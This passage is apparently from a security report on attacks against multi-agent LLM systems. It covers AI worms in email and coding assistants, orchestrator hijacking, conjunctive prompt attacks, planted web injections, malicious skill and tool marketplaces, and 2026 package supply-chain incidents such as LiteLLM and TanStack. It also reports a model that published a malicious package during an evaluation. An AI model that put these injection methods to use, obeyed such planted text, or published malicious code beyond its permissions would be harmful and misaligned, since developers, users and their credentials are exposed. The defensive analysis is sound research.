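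*Here Comes The AI Worm* (Cohen, Bitton and Nassi, 2024) showed that self-copying text can also spread between different people's assistants. The attack targeted an email assistant that stores incoming messages and retrieves relevant ones when it drafts a reply. If it retrieves the attacker's message, the draft can include both the attacker's instructions and private details from other emails. The recipient's assistant then stores that reply and can spread the instructions in the same way.

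*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports a test of a worm that spreads between AI email assistants, using 2,000 emails from 20 Enron employees. In one configuration, about one in five emails written by an infected assistant compromised another assistant. The victim didn't have to click on anything, but the assistant had to store and retrieve the message automatically. The researchers ran the test in a controlled system, not over public email.

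Attacks can also spread through coding assistants. Brodt and colleagues describe AgentHopper, a demonstration in which planted text persisted and spread through git repositories, the shared folders where programmers keep code and its history. This is closer to the software company's situation, because its coding agent writes to a repository that other people's agents may read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) extends the research to worms that move between agent platforms, also under controlled conditions.

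### When an infection spreads and when it dies out

In *Agent Smith*, Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024) worked out when self-copying material would spread through a large population. They simulated up to a million agents that all ran on LLaVA-1.5, a small model that can read images. The attacker put one image in one agent's memory. The image had been altered so that agents would keep choosing it for their conversations and would say harmful things when they saw it.

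In each round, the agents pair up at random. One agent in each pair asks a question and shows an image from its memory, and the other answers and saves the image, so only the agent that asks can infect its partner. Let c be the share of agents that carry the infectious image, β the chance that a carrier infects a clean partner when it asks the question, and γ the chance that a carrier loses the infectious image during a round.

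In a random pair, the chance that the asker has the image and the answerer doesn't is c(1 − c). There are half as many pairs as agents, so new infections raise the share of carriers by βc(1 − c)/2. Meanwhile, a share γc of the agents lose the image. The share in the next round is therefore

c + βc(1 − c)/2 − γc.

Early on, c is tiny, so 1 − c is almost 1 and each round multiplies the number of carriers by about 1 + β/2 − γ. If β is more than twice γ, the infection grows until the share of agents carrying the image levels off at 1 − 2γ/β. Otherwise it dies out, however many agents carried the image at the start.

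With β = 0.8 and γ = 0.1, for example, the number of carriers grows by about 30% per round at first, and the infection levels off at

1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75% of the agents.

With β = 0.3 and γ = 0.2, the number of carriers shrinks by at least 5% per round. Even if a quarter of the agents started with the image, fewer than 2% would still have it after 50 rounds.

Gu and colleagues report that almost all of the million agents became infected within 27 to 31 rounds. That is hard to reconcile with their equation, under which the number of carriers can grow by at most 50% per round on average, so one carrier would become fewer than 300,000 after 31 rounds. The threshold doesn't depend on the reported figure, and it still gives defenders a clear target of making agents lose the image faster or pass it on less often. Gu and colleagues left open how to build a practical defence that does this.

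Memory affects both rates. In the simulation, each agent stored a fixed number of images, and new ones pushed out the oldest, so a shorter memory raised γ. In Lee and Tiwari's simulated town of 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents, each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by how important the model had rated them. When the planted text also manipulated those ratings, it infected every agent in a town of 10 in 4.7 turns on average, and every agent in a town of 50 in about 11. Without the manipulation, the infection soon disappeared.

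The same reasoning gives a rough estimate for the email worm. If one in five emails infects a new assistant, an infected assistant that writes 20 emails to clean assistants will infect about four of them, and the worm will grow. If it writes three before someone deletes the hostile message, it will infect 0.6 assistants on average, and the worm will die out. This assumes that every email has the same chance of working, which is unlikely because the assistant has to retrieve the hostile message each time.

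These models are less useful for a pipeline of four agents with fixed roles. Hostile text may reach its target in only two or three handovers, and an attacker doesn't need to infect most of the agents if one of them can publish releases.

### Harmless parts that combine

The attacks described so far all contain text that a good filter might recognise. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026), in *Conjunctive Prompt Attacks in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, split the attack into parts that each look harmless. They assume a system in which one agent divides the user's request and sends the pieces to specialist agents. Outside suppliers may run some of the specialists, and the system's operator can't see those specialists' instructions.

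The attacker alters one specialist's prompt template, the fixed text that surrounds every task it receives, and includes a key phrase in the request. The template causes harm only if the part of the request with that phrase reaches the specialist. In the software pipeline, the company might rent its review agent from a supplier that an attacker has compromised. The altered template could tell the agent to treat changes with a certain phrase in the description as already approved, and a bug report could supply the phrase. The attack works like a backdoor, except that the hidden part is in a prompt instead of the model's parameters.

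For a request to succeed, the right agent has to receive the phrase and the template then has to work. If the phrase reaches the altered agent 70% of the time and the template works 80% of the time, the attack succeeds in

0.7 × 0.8 = 56% of requests.

Arif and colleagues searched for the best positions for the phrase and the template. They tested three layouts: a star with one agent in the middle, a chain, and a network whose messages can branch and merge but never loop back. For each set-up, they compared runs with neither part of the attack, with only the phrase, with only the template, and with both. They report that the search made the attack succeed substantially more often in all three layouts, and that either part alone rarely set it off. Neither guard models that check one message at a time nor restrictions on tools reliably stopped the attack.

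The researchers assume a powerful attacker who both writes the request and controls one of the agents. They say this attacker can't change how the system assigns work, yet they let the attacker choose how strongly the key phrase attracts a task to the altered agent. They counted a run as successful if that agent's output contained a special marker, so the experiment shows that a task with the key phrase can reach the altered agent and trigger it, but not how much damage would follow.

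An attacker may still be able to influence the assignment of work through an agent's description of itself. Qiao and colleagues had GPT-4o and a Gemini model choose between agents for 106 flight-booking tasks, using only these descriptions. They added a copy of the ticket agent whose description repeated the original text three times. The models picked the copy 89.6% of the time on average. When two descriptions differed in tone, the models chose the agent with the more positive one about 98% of the time. A supplier who writes an agent's description could therefore attract tasks without changing the software that assigns them.

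### Layouts that contain the harm

*On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) provides the best evidence that pipelines can tolerate a bad agent. The researchers introduced mistakes into one agent's work in six multi-agent systems and measured performance on four kinds of task. In a hierarchy, where one agent directs two others that also talk to each other, performance fell by only 5.5%. In the other two layouts, it fell by 10.5% and 23.7%.

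They also tried to catch mistakes by letting each agent challenge the others' work and by adding an inspector that reviewed and corrected messages. These measures fixed up to 96.4% of the faulty agent's errors.

This is good news about corrupted results, but unlike a merely faulty agent, one that an attacker controls can be made to produce the errors that reviewers are most likely to miss, and to write text that influences the inspector as well. Average performance is also a poor measure of security. A coding agent that adds a malicious package to one fix in 200 would barely change the pipeline's score, but releasing one of those fixes could be enough for the attacker.

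Layouts that cope well with mistakes may still be easy to hijack. Both of AutoGen's orchestrators acted on the false error in about 70% of web runs. Round Robin, which calls agents in a fixed order instead of letting an orchestrator choose, had the highest rate of all. The code-running agent always gets a turn, so the attacker doesn't need to persuade an orchestrator to call it.

Qiao and colleagues found a few cases in which an attack failed to spread. They gave one agent in a group chat a secret and tried to extract it with injected prompts. The agent revealed the secret once, and the other two agents did not repeat it. But the researchers ran each test only three to five times, on a small model, so this is weak evidence. They also found that a prompt that worked on one agent was likely to work on the others, which ran on the same model.

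How narrow an agent's tools are can matter more than its place in the layout. In one test, Lupinacci and colleagues replaced the general command line with ping, a program that checks whether another computer is reachable. A single agent could still run the attacker's command, because it passed ping an address with the command attached. When one agent had to ask another to use ping, the attack failed on all the models they tested, because the second agent took only the address it needed and dropped the attached command.

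The researchers then used `find`, a program that searches for files but can also run commands on the files it finds. The multi-agent attack worked on all three models. An operator who relies on narrow tools therefore has to check everything a tool can do, including options the agent has no reason to use.

### From laboratory pipelines to deployed ones

A deployed pipeline has the weakness that Triedman and colleagues exploited if outside text can reach its orchestrator as an error report and the orchestrator can call an agent that runs code.

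The success rates transfer less well to deployed pipelines. They could be too high, because the laboratory systems opened the hostile file at a user's request and could run code without a person's approval. They could also be too low, because the researchers mostly used a small number of prepared texts.

Slow attacks are largely missing from the evidence. Chu classified 116 papers by the part of the system they concerned and how long the attack or defence took to play out. Some papers fitted several categories, so the classification had 144 entries. Only nine were about slow or delayed threats at the level of coordination between agents, their wider ecosystem or their governance. A hostile note that passes from one agent's memory to another's over several weeks would be a threat of this kind.

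An operator can get a better estimate by testing the whole pipeline with its real permissions. The software company could file hostile bug reports in a sealed copy of its system and count how many lead to a bad release. Testing each agent separately could miss an attack like the false error.

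## Counts of malicious packages and planted instructions in the wild

Published totals for malicious packages in 2025 range from 111 to 454,600, and both numbers appear in the same report. Counts of planted instructions and malicious agent add-ons also vary widely, mostly because people counted different things. None of these totals measures how many agents attackers took over, because the scanners examine what people publish, not who installs or reads it.

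### Malicious packages on npm and PyPI

Safety, a firm that sells a firewall for package installs, publishes monthly counts of malicious packages on npm and PyPI. Aguirre's *Open Source Supply Chain Threats* reported 1,228 for December 2025, and Aguirre later reported 652 for January 2026 and 507 for February. The firm combines public databases with its own detector, and people review what the detector flags. Some of the flagged packages are researchers' tests or puzzles from hacking contests rather than attacks.

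Bulk uploads make the monthly figures volatile. In February, 131 of the packages appeared within three days. PyPI's share of the total tripled from 11% in December to 33% in February, mainly because the number of malicious npm packages fell from 1,092 to 340. The number on PyPI rose only from 136 to 167.

Phoenix Security's *The Acceleration* groups malicious packages into campaigns. It lists 14 campaigns with 111 malicious package versions for 2025, and 37 campaigns with 497 versions for 2026 up to 7 June. For February it lists 26 versions, compared with Aguirre's 507 packages, so Phoenix seems to track selected attacks rather than every malicious package found.

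A single self-spreading worm produced 226 of the 497 versions. Such a worm uses stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of every package it can reach, so one break-in can add hundreds to the count. Without the worm, the 2026 figure would be 271, still more than twice the figure for all of 2025.

Phoenix took the total of 454,600 from another source. It averages about 38,000 packages a month, 31 times Aguirre's count for December. A total that large probably consists mostly of packages that scripts uploaded in bulk, including spam that would do little to anyone who installed it. For comparison, *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) reports that npm and PyPI together had about five million registered names in July 2026.

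Coding agents don't choose packages at random, so dividing one of these totals by five million wouldn't measure an agent's risk. One bad release of a package the agent already uses matters more than thousands of spam packages it will never come across.

Phoenix also cites figures from ReversingLabs, another security firm, showing that npm malware more than doubled in 2025 while PyPI malware fell by 43%. Phoenix credits PyPI's two-factor authentication and trusted publishing for the drop, and argues that attackers went elsewhere. That may be partly right, but those measures mainly protect existing accounts and don't stop someone from publishing malware from a new account.

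### Package names that models invent

Models that write code sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, and an attacker can register the invented names. Spracklen and colleagues published the standard measurement in 2025, using 576,000 code samples from 16 models released between mid-2023 and mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages that commercial models mentioned didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

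In April 2026, Churilov gave the same prompts to Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2, and checked the package names against the live registries in November. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of package mentions named packages that didn't exist. Commercial models have therefore improved little on the 2024 average, while DeepSeek, the only open model in the test, has caught up with them. Earlier versions of the study reported 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they counted correct import statements as invented packages when the import name differed from the package name.

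An attacker needs names that models invent repeatedly. All five models invented the same 104 names. These were fewer than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but 42% of all mentions of invented packages. An attacker can't register all of them, because the registries block some names and reserve others for particular organisations.

Few people seem to be trying this. Within about six months, people had registered 25 of the 2,282 names, or about 1%. One of the 25 carried malware, two were empty, and Churilov didn't inspect the contents of the other 22. The list of shared names was publicly available by mistake during those months, but people registered the listed names no more often than the others, though the comparison was too small to detect anything but a large effect. Models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it.

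The 3.6% to 5.0% isn't the chance that a coding agent installs malware. Trying to install an unregistered name only produces an error, after which the agent will probably try something else. Churilov tested models answering single prompts, not agents that can search a registry before choosing a package.

A package name that a model invents can spread after the model writes it down once. CSO Online's *Supply-chain attacks take aim at your AI coding agents* (2026) describes one such name, which a model put into instructions for coding agents and which then spread to 237 GitHub repositories. Charlie Eriksen, a researcher at Aikido Security, registered the name in January 2026 before an attacker could, and downloads began immediately. Some of the downloads may have come from automated mirrors, but they also suggest that agents were following the instructions.

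### Packages written to attract coding agents

Attackers can also write a package description that persuades an agent to choose their package. ReversingLabs found such a campaign, which it named PromptMink and attributed to a North Korean group. According to CSO Online, the bait was a working software kit for the Solana cryptocurrency network. The kit depended on a second package that stole data, but was not malicious itself. The attackers replaced the second package over time, so the kit could stay up and build a respectable download history.

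The bait packages had unusually detailed README files, with boasts about how well the packages worked. ReversingLabs concluded that the attackers had written the files for language models. It found two signs that the files had persuaded agents. One was a bot's post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, which the attackers may have written themselves. The other was a hackathon project in which Claude Opus was listed as co-author of the change that added the kit. The project is better evidence than the post, but it doesn't show whether the model or the human chose the package, or whether the malware ran.

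The method is plausible because the models in Qiao and colleagues' experiment favoured agents with repetitive or positive descriptions. As with planted text, attackers can also practise on the model they expect to face, which they can't do with human victims.

### Planted instructions on the public web

In April 2026, Google published the results of a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. Its researchers searched for typical phrases, had a Gemini model judge the intent of each match, and reviewed the results by hand. Most of the injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to improve search rankings or keep AI agents away. A small number tried to steal data, and some tried to delete the user's files, but Google found them crude and thought many were experiments.

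Google reported that malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026 but gave no totals, so the increase could be a few dozen pages or many thousands.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a fourth colleague searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 crawl for 3,963 phrases. They rejected more than half of the 27,860 matches, many of them because the pages only discussed prompt injection. That left 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight pages per million searched.

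Site operators planted 81% of these. Only 220 injections, or 1.8%, were in comments and other user posts, which are the closest equivalent to a hostile bug report.

Searches of two catalogues of internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387. The researchers sorted all of these by purpose, and some had more than one:

| What the planted text tries to do | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
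| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Prevent reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Get an AI visitor to reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the instructions for no clear reason | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

The disruptive group includes 157 attempts to make the system run commands, some of them destructive. Most of the rest are nuisances, and the most common wording, a request for random numbers, appeared 3,504 times. Of the pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, 66% already contained an injection then, which fits a standing notice to web crawlers better than an attack on particular victims.

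Khodayari and colleagues then tested 100 of the injections on 13 models, using four versions of each page. They asked the models to summarise the page, and the models followed the planted text instead in 81 of 5,200 runs (1.6%). Another 654 runs failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model. The models had no tools, so the test doesn't show what an agent would have done.

Both searches start from known phrases, such as an order to ignore earlier instructions, so they are much better at finding crude injections than good ones. They would probably miss injections that look like routine office policies, which got past filters in Nasr and colleagues' experiments. Common Crawl also omits pages behind a login and injections that a site shows only to AI agents. The count of thirteen attempted thefts is therefore a minimum, and the true number could be much higher.

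### Marketplaces for agent skills

A skill is a package for agents that contains instructions for a task, often with scripts and dependencies. ClawHub, the largest public registry of skills, serves users of the agent OpenClaw. It had a few thousand skills in early February 2026, when several groups looked for malicious ones.

In a technical report for the security firm Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 (1.9%) were malicious. They didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged, so the real number was probably higher. The scanner found a critical problem in 13.4% of skills and some kind of problem in 36.8%, though the latter includes skills that only read strangers' web pages or handle passwords carelessly. The survey *SoK: Agentic Skills* (2026) gives 36.8% as the "malicious-skill rate", about 19 times the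 confirmed rate.

Other counts were higher. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 and later raised its count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026). *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) reports at least 1,184 by 5 February, all from twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. *SkillGate* (2026) says those 1,184 made up roughly a fifth of the skills then listed.

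The fifth of listings that were malicious doesn't measure the share of installs that were, because skills were very easy to publish and Snyk's team counted a renamed copy as a separate skill. Download figures don't show how many people were affected either, because attackers inflated them.

Phoenix flagged 15.6% of 42,480 skills as risky. The rules that triggered most often detect shell commands and outgoing connections, which many useful skills need, so this figure is a poor measure of how many skills are malicious.

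### Marketplaces for tool servers

Counts of malicious MCP servers, which supply tools to agents, differ even more. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, downloaded the official registry in August 2026 and scanned the code of 14,353 of its 21,643 servers. The scan found no obvious cases of tool poisoning, in which a tool's description contains hidden instructions to the model. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 running servers that were reachable from the internet in July and flagged 47 for tool poisoning.

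The two studies covered different servers and used different detectors. Kraishan's rules excluded defensive wording by design, such as a warning not to treat text as an instruction, and could have missed disguised attacks. It is hard to know how many of the 47 were real without a manual check.

Kraishan checked a sample of the scanner's other findings by hand, and only 56% were correct. Only 17% were correct for command injection, a flaw that lets an outsider run commands. The scanner reported serious weaknesses in 11.1% of servers, which fell to about 7.6% after correction. Most of these servers were open to the network without proper access controls, so carelessness was a much more common problem than malice.

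A clean scan can also go out of date quickly. Of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version, 370 had moved to a different host while keeping the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these moves were routine, but a routine move and a takeover look the same in the registry. The registry also doesn't record tool descriptions, so someone could add hidden instructions to a server's descriptions without changing its entry.

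Some counts include any server that could be misused, whether or not anyone has misused it. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) found at least one risky tool on 27% of 1,360 MCP servers. Only two servers individually met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft, but an agent connected to several servers could meet them through a combination of tools.

### How many flaws an agent can reach

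To test how much a scanner's warnings matter in practice, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026 for mistakes by honest authors. Among the small minority of skills whose dependencies they could identify, 49.6% relied on a version with a publicly known vulnerability. But text supplied by an agent could reach the vulnerable code in only 3.0% of the affected skills.

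Flaws in the skills' own code were rarer but more serious. Li and colleagues confirmed 315 skills in which text from an agent could run as a command. They tried to exploit 22 such flaws in a sealed test environment and succeeded with 21.

They also ran 200 flagged skills with a live agent and planted instructions in the content it read. For example, a travel skill might take a city name from a web page, where an attacker could put a command instead. The agent ran the attacker's command with 48.5% of the skills, but the command reached a flaw in the skill itself in only 5.0%. In almost all the other cases, the agent's own shell ran the command before the skill started. A harness that passed input such as the city name directly to the skill, without a shell, could have prevented those attacks, but repairing the skills would not have.

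## Incidents with malicious packages and hijacked dependencies

The best-documented package attacks of 2026 came through projects that people already trusted, so the attackers didn't have to persuade anyone to install something new. Several of these projects exist mainly to build AI agents or connect them to models. These attacks are good evidence that one foothold can be enough, although the foothold was usually in a developer's account or a build system rather than a model.

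### How one stolen credential leads to many bad packages

Most of these attacks follow the same sequence. The attacker takes over a maintainer's account, or the automated system that builds and publishes a project, and releases a new version containing malware. Other projects that accept a range of versions then install the new one, and the malware runs during installation, on import or when Python next starts. It collects keys and tokens. If any of these allow publishing packages, the attacker uses them to infect more projects in the same way.

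Two attacks in 2025 were forerunners. In August, malicious versions of Nx, a tool for building JavaScript projects, looked for AI command-line assistants on victims' machines and prompted any they found to search for files worth stealing. In September, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread to several hundred packages by using stolen npm tokens to publish infected versions of its victims' packages.

### Why a cautious model doesn't help

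Code in a package runs without going through the model. If a coding agent updates a library that an attacker hijacked an hour ago, the harness can check only the install command, and the model receives only what the installer prints. The malicious code can therefore steal a key without the model ever receiving a request that it would refuse.

Nx was a partial exception because its malware relied on AI assistants for some of its work, and some of them refused. But malware can search a disk without an assistant.

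When choosing a package, a cautious model may still detect a misspelt name or a project with no history before installing anything. But a hijacked dependency has the right name and a good reputation, and updating it is routine, so the model has little reason to reject the update.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a gateway that lets applications call models from many companies through one interface. A machine that runs it often holds keys for several AI services, and many agent frameworks install it as a dependency.

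Attackers got into LiteLLM through a security scanner. Dholakia and Jaff explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that LiteLLM's build process ran a scanner called Trivy without pinning it to a specific version, and that attackers had already compromised Trivy. All the build steps shared one environment, so the compromised scanner could read the long-lived credentials stored there for publishing LiteLLM. On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM straight to PyPI, without changing its main source code.

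The malware in the first version, 1.82.7, ran only when a program imported the gateway component. Version 1.82.8 followed 13 minutes later and added a startup file. Willison (2026) pointed out in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8* that installing this version was enough to trigger the malware. The startup file actually runs the next time Python starts, but on a build machine that is usually seconds later. Both versions collected cloud credentials, SSH keys and any secrets in environment variables.

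A bug in the second version made the attack visible, according to FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack*. The version's startup file launched another Python process, which ran the startup file again, and so on until the machine was overwhelmed. FutureSearch was the first to report the attack to PyPI, according to its *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026), and hundreds of bots soon buried the public discussion under spam.

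Proulx (2026), in *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM*, reports that the attackers also used a compromised GitHub account to close the public security report, deface 15 of LiteLLM's repositories and wipe 182 personal ones. They also made 70 private repositories public.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. Dholakia and Jaff say about 40 minutes and FutureSearch says 46, but PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) puts the time from upload to quarantine at two hours and 32 minutes. PyPI's figure is probably the best because PyPI carried out the quarantine. If it is right, someone who installed LiteLLM at noon UTC could still have received a bad version, more than half an hour after the shorter estimates say they were gone. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) told users to check any installation made between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC. Users of the official Docker image, a ready-made copy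 of the software, were safe because it pins its dependencies to specific versions.

### The version ranges that let it in

FutureSearch found 2,337 packages on PyPI that list LiteLLM as a direct dependency. Of these, 2,054 (88%) had version requirements that accepted the malicious releases:

| Version requirement | Packages | Accepted the bad releases |
|---|---|---|
| None | 283 | Yes |
| A minimum version only | 1,388 | Yes |
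| An upper limit above the bad releases | 383 | Yes |
| An upper limit below the bad releases | 74 | No |
| One exact, safe version | 209 | No |

The 88% is a share of packages, some of which may have had no new users that morning. An application with an older lockfile was also safe, even if its version range allowed the malicious release. But a library's lockfile protects only its developers. When anyone else installs the library, the package manager picks the newest version of each dependency that the library's published range allows.

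The count also leaves out indirect exposure, in which a project uses a framework that uses LiteLLM. SOCRadar (2026) lists CrewAI, one of the frameworks that Triedman and colleagues successfully attacked with false error messages, among the packages that could install LiteLLM as a dependency.

PyPI estimated how many installations were fetching the latest version. People normally install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week, or about 1,700 times a minute. They downloaded the bad versions more than 119,000 times in 152 minutes, which gives

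119,000 / 152 = 783 per minute, and 783 / 1,700 = 46%.

PyPI rounds this to 40–50%. Exact version requirements and lockfiles probably protected many of the others.

### From downloads to stolen data

PyPI's figure of 119,000 downloads and the 46,996 that FutureSearch counted over a shorter window could each overstate or understate the number of victims. A build server may download the package again each time it rebuilds a project, and a mirror may copy it without ever running it. But one download can also end up in an image that runs on many machines.

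FutureSearch counts each of the 23,142 pip downloads of version 1.82.8 as a separate environment where the malware ran, but that figure is much too exact and probably too high. Version 1.82.7 did no harm, even when actually installed, unless a program imported the gateway component.

Evidence of theft emerged in August, when the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). The archive is strong evidence of large-scale theft, but the theft can't all be attributed to LiteLLM. SOCRadar says the data collection began with the compromise of the Trivy scanner, five days before LiteLLM's malicious release. Some of the organisations may have lost data through Trivy without ever installing LiteLLM.

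Counts of the machines that ran a package are much rarer than download totals. According to Anadolu Agency, Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that one of its own models had published a malicious package during a misconfigured security evaluation, and that the package had run on 15 outside systems. That figure is tiny compared with the download totals, but it counts only systems where the code ran. The case also shows that an agent with internet access can publish a malicious package as well as fall victim to one.

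### TanStack, Mistral AI and Guardrails AI, May 2026

TanStack is a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On 11 May, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). One of the packages, react-router, normally has about 12.7 million downloads a week.

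The attacker, an outsider, copied TanStack's repository, added malicious code to the copy and proposed it as a change, which anyone may do. One of TanStack's automated workflows was set to run with the project's own privileges even when a stranger proposed the change. The attacker used this workflow to put files into the build cache, which stores files for later builds to reuse. The release process then loaded those files, and the attacker's code took a token from the running process.

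This is the same path as the one from the triage agent to the release agent, but it ran through ordinary software and did not require manipulating a model. A process that strangers could influence wrote something that a process with publishing rights later trusted.

*Mini Shai-Hulud May 11 Wave (CVE-2026-45321)* (NewMaxx, 2026) describes the malware as carrying SLSA attestations, which are signed records of how and where a package was built. Such a record can be accurate even for a malicious package if the attacker has taken over the real build system. A user who checked the package's origin would have found nothing wrong.

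An outside researcher detected the attack within 20 to 26 minutes, and the maintainers marked the malicious versions as deprecated within the hour, according to Rescana's *TanStack npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). Deprecated versions can still be installed. npm's rules blocked their immediate removal because other packages depended on them, so the files remained available for hours, according to devtake. The project had no alerting of its own and learned of the attack from a third party, according to TanStack's post-mortem.

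By then the malware had spread to other companies' packages. NewMaxx reports at least 169 packages and 373 malicious versions by 12 May, and warns that the totals depend on who is counting. LiteLLM (2026) reports more than 170 packages on npm and two on PyPI.

The compromised PyPI packages were `mistralai`, which programs use to call Mistral AI's models, and `guardrails-ai`, a library for checking model output. An operator might well have added `guardrails-ai` to make an agent safer. Like Trivy in March, it gave the attacker another way in, because a protective tool runs with the same permissions as any other dependency.

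The malware in `mistralai` ran when a program imported the package, so a machine that had installed it but never imported it hadn't yet triggered the theft. This wave didn't affect LiteLLM, which sends requests directly to Mistral's service and doesn't use the package.

Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was one of the victims. Its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) says that the attackers reached its GitHub environment but not its customers' production systems. Grafana hired the security firm Mandiant to check its findings. Other victims may have fared differently, but Grafana's case shows that a stolen developer credential can be serious without giving an attacker access to everything.

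The attack was part of a longer campaign. heise online's *Supply chain attack on TanStack* (2026) reports that Socket, a firm that monitors packages, dates the campaign to 29 April and suspects TeamPCP. Proulx holds the same group responsible for the March attack on LiteLLM.

### Mastra, June 2026

Mastra is a JavaScript framework for building AI agents. On 17 June, an attacker used a former contributor's npm account, which still had publishing rights, to republish all 143 Mastra packages between 01:15 and 02:00 UTC, according to Chainguard's *@mastra npm scope takeover* (2026).

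The attacker put the malware in a new dependency, easy-day-js, rather than in Mastra's own code. The name resembles that of dayjs, a popular date library. OX Security (2026) found that the first version of easy-day-js was clean and a later one contained the malware. Someone who inspected only the changed Mastra packages would have seen just an added dependency with an ordinary name.

An install script in easy-day-js downloaded a program that steals cryptocurrency wallets and another that gives the attacker remote control of the machine. The script then deleted itself. A month later, npm began blocking install scripts by default, which would have stopped this attack unless a developer or an agent had approved the script.

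Wiz (2026) counted 116 packages republished in 27 minutes, though this may be only part of the attack. Estimates of the packages' combined weekly downloads vary more, from over 1.1 million (Likhith, 2026) to about 8 million (OX Security). These download figures measure normal traffic to Mastra's packages, not how many people fetched the malicious versions, and each installation of a project that uses ten Mastra packages counts as ten downloads.

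npm removed the packages and revoked the attacker's access after Microsoft (2026) shared its findings. Microsoft attributes the attack with high confidence to Sapphire Sleet, a North Korean state group that it also blames for the axios hijack. The known aim was theft from the people who build agents, and control over the agents themselves would have been a by-product.

### A mail tool that kept copies, September 2025

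The attacker behind postmark-mcp published the npm package themselves rather than hijacking an existing one. It let agents send email through Postmark, a real email service that had no connection with the package. The first 15 versions worked as described. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that sent a blind copy of every email to the publisher, according to Koi Security, the firm that discovered it.

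The agent's model called the tool to send an email, and the tool sent it and reported success. The extra copy appeared in neither the request nor the result, so neither the model nor a harness that checked every tool call could have detected it. Someone could have caught it only by reading the package's code or monitoring the outgoing mail.

The bad version was available for about a week before Koi published its findings. Koi put the package's downloads at around 1,500 a week and estimated that about 300 organisations were using it. That estimate rests on a guess that a fifth of the downloads were active installations. The publisher deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact, but this did not remove it from agents that already had it installed.

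### LiteLLM again, October 2026

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the second attack on LiteLLM to 27 May, when somebody at the company put a configuration file into a public repository. The file contained the master key to the platform on which LiteLLM ran experimental coding agents. The team noticed the mistake, overwrote the file and listed the exposed keys for cancellation, but never cancelled the master key.

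The platform held a GitHub token so that the agents could propose changes to code. The token was unrestricted and belonged to an owner of the whole organisation. On 10 October, the attacker used the master key to get into the platform and took the token, which allowed them to change every repository the company had.

The attacker then ran workflows that collected the secrets stored in those repositories, including similar tokens from two engineers. The attacker seems to have been most interested in keys for AI services. They also tried to make the release process fetch its code from their own repository, but couldn't get the change approved, so they used the owner's token to switch off the protection and made the change anyway.

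Normally, a release also needed approval from an account tied to one device in the office. LiteLLM had relaxed this rule earlier that week so that any two engineers could publish urgent fixes. The attacker had two engineers' tokens, and used one to request the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang acknowledge that someone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

LiteLLM had strengthened its release process after March with signed images, a private release repository and trusted publishing, according to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*. FutureSearch had argued that trusted publishing would have prevented the March attack, and it would at least have left no PyPI password for the scanner to steal. It didn't help in October because the attacker controlled the process whose identity PyPI trusted, and LiteLLM's own system built and signed the malware.

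The malicious version was on PyPI from 11:39 to 13:23 UTC on 21 October, and Docker images containing it stayed available until 14:20, according to Help Net Security. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, found that the malware ran every time Python started. It looked for login files belonging to the coding agents Codex, Claude, Gemini and Cursor. It also tried to read the gateway's database of keys for AI services, though researchers couldn't tell whether this had worked on any particular system.

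The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) cites a count by Wiz of about 49,000 downloads. LiteLLM had about 23 million downloads a week by then, so PyPI's method from March gives

49,000 / 104 = 471 per minute, and 471 / 2,280 = 21%.

That is less than half the March share. More users may have fixed their versions after the first attack, but the two counts come from different sources and neither includes Docker images.

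This time there is direct evidence that the attacker used the stolen credentials. Wiz saw the attacker testing Amazon cloud credentials about four and a half hours after the data left victims' machines, so an operator who found the malicious package at the end of the working day was too late to prevent this. The attacker also checked which AI models the credentials could reach and, in a few cases, then listed the victim's users and access keys.

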